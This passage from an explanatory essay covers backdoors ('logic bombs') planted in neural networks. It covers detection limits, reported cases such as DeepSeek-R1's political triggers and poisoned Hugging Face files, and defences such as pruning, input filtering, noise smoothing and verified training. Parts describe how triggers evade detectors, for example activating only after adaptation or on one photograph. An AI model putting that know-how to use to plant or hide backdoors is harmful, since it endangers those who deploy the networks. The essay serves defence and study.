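The example also slightly overstates the detector's accuracy. If the scores of clean and trojaned networks follow two bell curves of the same width, catching 90 per cent of trojaned networks with 10 per cent false alarms corresponds to an AUC of about 0.965. The best trigger-inversion results in the image rounds were between 0.86 and 0.93. Under the same assumption, a detector with an AUC of 0.9, set to make both kinds of error equally often, would catch about 82 per cent of trojaned networks and raise an alarm for 18 per cent of clean ones.

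A recipient could run a second detector on the networks that set off the first. If the two detectors made their errors independently, two alarms would raise the chance of a trojan from 0.1 per cent to about 7.5 per cent. But a natural trojan that sets off one search for triggers will often set off another, so the second alarm usually adds less than independent errors would imply. Printing the recovered trigger and photographing it next to real objects would be more useful, because it would show whether the weakness works in practice, though not who put it there.

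A pass reduces the chance of a trojan from one in 1,000 to about one in 9,000, but only for the kind of trojan used to measure the 90 per cent detection rate. For a logic bomb that responds to a single photograph, trigger inversion would raise an alarm no more often than for a clean network, or 10 per cent of the time in this example. A pass would then leave the chance of such a logic bomb unchanged.

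## What can a recipient do when no test can clear a network?

A recipient who has run every available test still has to decide whether to use the network. The decision depends on how likely it is that somebody planted a logic bomb, and on what the recipient can do about a trigger nobody has found.

### Documented cases

Attackers have put malicious code into model files several times. In January 2025, the security company ReversingLabs reported two such models on Hugging Face, a large public repository. Their files used pickle, a Python format that can run commands while a file loads, and these commands gave someone at a fixed internet address remote control of the computer. Hugging Face's scanner had not flagged the files. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours of the report, but they had apparently been there for more than eight months, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious ML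 models found on Hugging Face Hub*. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes more files of this kind.

No one seems to have confirmed a case of a logic bomb planted in the weights of a network in real use. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers are "not currently being seen in the wild", and that tests of models from repositories, using TrojAI's methods, had found no coordinated attack on widely used systems.

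Some claims to the contrary rest on weaker examples. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a company blog post, states that the risk has already materialised, but its example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers uploaded an altered language model. PromptRiskDB, an unofficial copy of the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, lists publishing poisoned models as "realized" and cites the malicious code on Hugging Face as the incident.

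The closest documented case involves DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese language model with public weights. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) found that the model wrote less secure code when a request mentioned certain political topics. Underhill (2025), in *CrowdStrike Finds Bias Triggers That Weaken DeepSeek-R1 Code Safety*, gives Tibet and the Uyghurs as examples and reports that vulnerabilities rose by nearly 50 per cent. According to Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code*, CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. CrowdStrike suspects the behaviour is a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's values, which would make it a natural trojan.

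The lack of confirmed cases is weak evidence that logic bombs are rare, because a planted wrong answer looks like any other mistake. Suppose each logic bomb had a 1 per cent chance of being reported. If 50 were in use, there would be a 60 per cent chance (0.99^50) that none had been reported. By the rule of three, about 300 would have to be in use for a 95 per cent chance of at least one report.

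Searching the repositories systematically would also be difficult. According to *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a scanner called Guardian has examined 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face. Running trigger inversion on each for ten minutes would take 85 years of computing time. If 10 per cent of clean networks set off an alarm, somebody would have to investigate nearly 450,000 alarms.

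Cost is unlikely to deter attackers. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes how Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer, used ten poisoned examples to plant a backdoor in a language model in about an hour for less than $100. But an attacker who only wants to take over a computer can do so more easily with malicious code, so logic bombs may be uncommon.

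### Repairing the weights

A recipient can try to damage a logic bomb without knowing its trigger. The method that takes the least computation is to retrain the network briefly on clean labelled images. But a dormant trigger detector causes no errors on these images, so retraining tends to leave it mostly unchanged. Two methods from TrojAI therefore disrupt the network before repairing it.

SEAM, short for "selective amnesia", first trains the network on clean images with random labels to erase both its ability to do its task and its response to the trigger. It then restores that ability with a small set of correctly labelled images. SEAM would not work on the toy sign classifier, whose x detector outputs zero on clean images whatever their labels. It presumably works best when the trigger shares weights with the ordinary task, as it often does in real networks.

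ETF-FT, from the San Diego team, replaces the last layer with a random symmetrical set of weights, freezes it, and retrains the earlier layers on a few clean images. In a thoroughly trained network, the last layer's weights for the different classes tend to point in directions that are equally far apart, such as 120 degrees for three classes, and the team found that trojans disturb this symmetry. In the toy classifier, replacing the last layer would remove the weight of 100 that links the detector to "speed limit". The detector would remain, with an arbitrary new link, so the x might still cause errors, though probably not the one its planter chose.

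Adapting a network can activate a logic bomb. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* (2026) describes BadBone, a research attack on image networks that developers download and adapt by prompt learning, a lightweight method of customisation. Before adaptation, the trigger worked 0.10 per cent of the time in one test, the same as in a clean network. After adaptation, triggers worked close to 99 per cent of the time. The detection tool Neural Cleanse detected none of the six tampered networks. One removal method, CLP, suppressed the backdoor but left the networks too damaged to rely on, and another, D-BR, left the backdoor in place. A recipient who adapts a network should therefore test it again afterwards.

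*Pruning* removes parts of a network. If a neuron never responds to clean images, the recipient can delete it without affecting the network's answers on those images. In the toy classifier, deleting the x detector would remove the logic bomb and change nothing else. Planters sometimes use such neurons. TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code* reports that Microsoft researchers planted a backdoor in a language model by modifying a handful of dormant neurons.

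Pruning fails when the neurons that detect the trigger also help to classify ordinary images. It can also remove useful neurons, since one that is inactive on summer photographs may be needed to recognise signs in snow. Fine-pruning combines pruning with further training, which can restore some of the lost accuracy.

Another of the San Diego team's methods, MergeGuard, removes some of the network's non-linear steps instead. It gradually replaces functions such as ReLU between fully connected layers with linear ones. Two neighbouring layers W₁ and W₂ then form a single layer, because

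W₂(W₁x) = (W₂W₁)x

ReLU provides the "if" in a logic bomb, so a condition that depends on the removed ReLUs can no longer work. The merging also shrinks the network, by up to 15 per cent in transformers. But it applies only to fully connected layers, so a detector in a convolutional layer, like the one in the toy classifier, would keep its ReLU.

The recipient can also distil the suspect network into a new one, since the students in the experiments described earlier almost never acquired artificial triggers. This should also help against a logic bomb tied to one photograph, as long as the student doesn't learn from that photograph. Distillation fails when the planted rule also affects ordinary images, and training a student from scratch can take much of the work the recipient hoped to avoid. A variant that takes less work uses a teacher to correct the suspect network itself, and Reese and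 colleagues cite work that neutralised trojans this way with 5 per cent of the clean training data.

### Screening inputs

The recipient can also leave the weights alone and check incoming images for triggers. This has an advantage over testing in advance, because an attacker can't use a trigger without showing it to the network.

One approach is to change each image slightly and see how the network's outputs vary. A team at the company Peraton applied a range of changes to clean images and recorded the normal variation. Their program rejects an image whose outputs vary unusually. It is more accurate when its designers correctly guess the kind of trigger, such as a colour filter or a polygon. A team from Boston University instead switched off random neurons and compared the network's confidence with and without them. They treated an image as suspicious if the confidence hardly changed, because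 a trigger might be determining the answer.

A recipient can also blur every image by replacing each pixel with the average of itself and its eight neighbours. If the toy trigger is in a dark corner, no pixel there can then be brighter than 5/9, because the x has only five bright pixels. The detector's five positive weights contribute at most 25/9, or about 2.8, so the bias of −4.5 keeps its output at zero. Blurring works on small, sharp patterns but would not stop a colour cast, and it also removes details that the network needs for its ordinary task.

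### Results from TrojAI's removal tests

SRI International developed a more elaborate filter, PSMA, which is itself a neural network. It compares the suspect network's internal activations for a new image with those for 300 reference images. One version rejects images that seem to contain a trigger, and another corrects the activations so that the network gives the right answer. SRI trained PSMA on the 288 sign classifiers from TrojAI's September 2022 round, half of which were trojaned.

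TrojAI scored such methods by a measure called *fidelity*:

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

where ASR is the attack success rate and accuracy means clean accuracy. For an untampered network, the first factor is 1, so only lost accuracy counts. In the image round of June 2024, the results were:

| Method | Remaining attack success | Clean accuracy, trojaned networks | Clean accuracy, untampered networks | Fidelity |
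|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting images | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting activations | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

Reese and colleagues give the last fidelity as 0.97 in their table and 0.94 in their text. The other figures support 0.94. If the original rates were close to 100 per cent, the fidelity is about 0.93 × 0.96 = 0.89 for trojaned networks and 0.98 for the other networks, which averages to 0.94. The same calculation reproduces the other two scores.

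Pruning harmed the untampered networks more than the trojaned ones. A recipient who prunes every downloaded network as a precaution would mostly prune untampered ones, and would lose about half of those networks' accuracy with no benefit.

PSMA's results are much better, but it was trained on networks much like those it was tested on, with patches as triggers. Few recipients have hundreds of trojaned networks to train such a filter on. PSMA also needs suitable reference images. In a separate experiment on the 2022 networks, attacks still succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time when the reference images came from the same source as the network's own, and 29.0 per cent when they came from elsewhere.

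Even in the best result, about one triggered image in 14 still worked, and an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and warn that a defender cannot be certain a treated network is clean.

### Adding noise

Some methods come with proofs. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proposed to neutralise backdoors by adding random noise to several copies of the input and averaging the network's answers. If an ordinary image and its triggered version are close, their noisy copies look much alike, so the two averages must also be close.

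This holds however maliciously the provider designed the network. Suppose that the answers lie between −1 and 1, that the noise in each pixel follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and that the trigger moves the image by a distance n. The two averages can then differ by at most

2 × (2Φ(n / 2σ) − 1)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The difference is small when n is much smaller than σ.

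A signature hidden in the lowest-order bits of 512 brightness values changes each value by at most 1/255 of the range from black to white, so n is at most √512/255, or about 0.09. With σ = 0.25, the averages differ by at most 0.28. If the average for the original image is 0.5, the average for the image with the trigger is at least 0.22. This is still positive, so the trigger cannot change the class.

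The toy x changes five pixels from 0 to 1, so n = √5, or about 2.2. With the same noise, the limit on the difference is practically 2, the whole range of answers, so the proof guarantees nothing. Reducing the limit to 0.28 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 6.3, more than six times the difference between black and white, which would make any sign unrecognisable. Much weaker noise would probably disable the toy detector, because it needs an exact pattern, but the proof doesn't show that such noise would disable other triggers.

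The recipient needs an upper limit on the trigger's size before choosing how much noise to add. An attacker who knows how much noise to expect can use a larger trigger. Adding more noise makes the network worse at its task. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest looking for larger triggers by other means, and warn that the method does not give absolute immunity.

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out a further weakness, which is that a provider who targets one input can make the network give the wrong answer for that input and everything near it. The network then gets the noisy copies wrong too, so their average is also wrong. The logic bomb for a single patient's photograph could work this way, since its later version tolerated slight noise and blur.

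### Removal without detection

To get round this problem, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues propose getting the answer for a suspicious input without ever running the network on that input or anything close to it. They compare this to washing your hands, which doesn't require knowing whether there are germs on them and does no harm if there are none.

Their introductory example is a program P that adds numbers and wraps round to zero at some limit, say 1,000. It gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs. To find 370 + 450, the user picks a random number u, such as 200, and asks P for three other sums:

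1. 370 + 200 = 570
2. 450 − 200 = 250
3. 570 + 250 = 820

Sabotaging the answer to 370 + 450 makes no difference, because the user almost certainly never asks for it. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). After about 100 repetitions with new values of u, the majority answer is wrong about one time in 100.

This works because in addition, the answer for one input is related in a known way to the answers for others. The paper extends the idea to networks whose true labels, or correct answers, have a similar structure. Suppose the true label is a number that depends linearly on the input. The defender picks two random points on a straight line through the suspicious input, runs the network on them, and uses the two outputs to extrapolate the label at the suspicious input. If the network gives 22 at a distance of 4 from the suspicious input and 28 at a distance of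 6, the label rises by 3 per unit of distance, so it should be 22 − 4 × 3 = 10 at the input itself. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the results.

The defender must choose the points so that each looks like a random input on its own. The network is accurate on most random inputs, so most of its answers will be good even if the attacker chose the suspicious input. But in many dimensions, random points tend to be far from that input, and small errors grow with distance along the line. In the basic version, the network must be 20n times as accurate as the answer the defender wants, where n is the number of dimensions. For a colour photograph with 150,528 numbers, that is a factor of about 3 million.

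A second method produces a whole clean network. It applies when inputs are random strings of +1s and −1s and the true labels depend mostly on a few patterns in them, as in a shallow decision tree. Any network that is accurate on average must contain the same patterns, whatever else its provider planted. The defender uses the network only to identify these patterns, then measures the strength of each with his own labelled data, so the new network is practically independent of the provider's choices.

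Both methods need a network with good average accuracy, which a recipient can check with labelled data. They make no assumption about how the provider built it and don't need access to the weights. But they assume that the true labels are close to a linear function of the input, or to one of the other functions the proofs cover, and that the recipient knows how the inputs are distributed. Nobody has shown that "stop sign" is close to any such function of an image's pixels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could eventually work for real systems.

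### Controlling how the network is made

A recipient who trains the network in-house doesn't have to trust a provider, but still has to trust the data, the architecture and the staff. Reese and colleagues explain that large image collections are sometimes spread over many web domains, and that when one of these domains expires, anybody can buy it and replace the images that developers download from it. A trigger in a copied architecture survives retraining from scratch. A Chinese news report alleged that an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had sabotaged model training by altering code.

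If the recipient cannot afford to train the network, the provider could prove that it ran the agreed program on the agreed data. Cryptographers have methods for this that let the recipient check the proof with far less work than the training took. The proof also has to cover the random numbers, since tampering with those alone is enough for an undetectable backdoor in some kinds of network. Goldwasser and colleagues list three ways to do this:

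- The recipient supplies the random numbers.
- The provider proves that it drew them correctly.
- Several servers generate them together.

In the third case, each server could choose a string of random bits and commit to it, as if sealing it in an envelope, before seeing the others' strings. The servers then reveal their strings and combine them, writing 1 in each position where an odd number of strings have a 1 and 0 elsewhere. The result is random as long as at least one server is honest.

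Producing such a proof takes the provider considerably more work than the training itself. The proof also helps only a recipient who already knows which program and data to use, because a network correctly trained on poisoned images would still be poisoned. Many recipients hire a provider for its expertise and let it make those choices, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave that harder case open.

A digital signature on the model file takes much less effort. It guarantees that the file hasn't changed since the provider signed it, as the entry on code signing in PromptRiskDB explains. Checking it would reveal whether an intruder had altered the weights in storage. This is a realistic danger, since Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company Wiz gained unauthorised access to private models on Hugging Face. But a signature can't reveal a logic bomb added before signing,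 including one planted by the provider, though it does show whom to hold responsible.

### Official recommendations

Reese and colleagues recommend that a dedicated team or a certification body test networks before organisations use them in critical systems. Because no single safeguard is sufficient, they also advise combining careful sourcing of data, checks on a network's origin, filters on its inputs, ordinary computer security and continuous monitoring.

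The ATLAS catalogue similarly recommends signatures and an "AI bill of materials", a list of a system's components that can help users spot untrustworthy ones. It also recommends that developers ensure trained models do not respond to potential backdoor triggers. Testing can make this more likely, but no existing test can ensure it for a network from an untrusted provider.

### Limiting what one answer can cause

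A recipient can limit the damage from a remaining logic bomb by running two networks from independent providers, acting automatically only when they agree, and sending disagreements to a person. Unlike the earlier comparison on test images, this one also runs during an attack, when the trigger has to appear. If each network misclassifies 3 per cent of images, a system that handles 10,000 images a day would send at most 600 to a person. The comparison still fails if both networks contain the same trigger, which can happen when both providers adapted the same downloaded network.

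The recipient can also check the network's output against information from outside it. A door can require a badge as well as a recognised face, a car can look up stop signs on a map, and a clinic can have a doctor examine a lesion that the network classifies as benign. The planter then has to defeat the second check too, unless the people or systems responsible for it simply defer to the network.

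Where a second check on every case is too expensive, the recipient can check a random sample. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues imagine a tax authority whose network decides which returns need an audit, and a provider that sells tax evaders the small changes that get a fraudulent return approved. Suppose the authority also audited 2 per cent of the approved returns, chosen at random by a process the provider could not influence. If the provider had 50 customers, there would be a 64 per cent chance of at least one of them being audited. The auditors would then have a fraudulent return that the network had approved, and could look for what was unusual about it.
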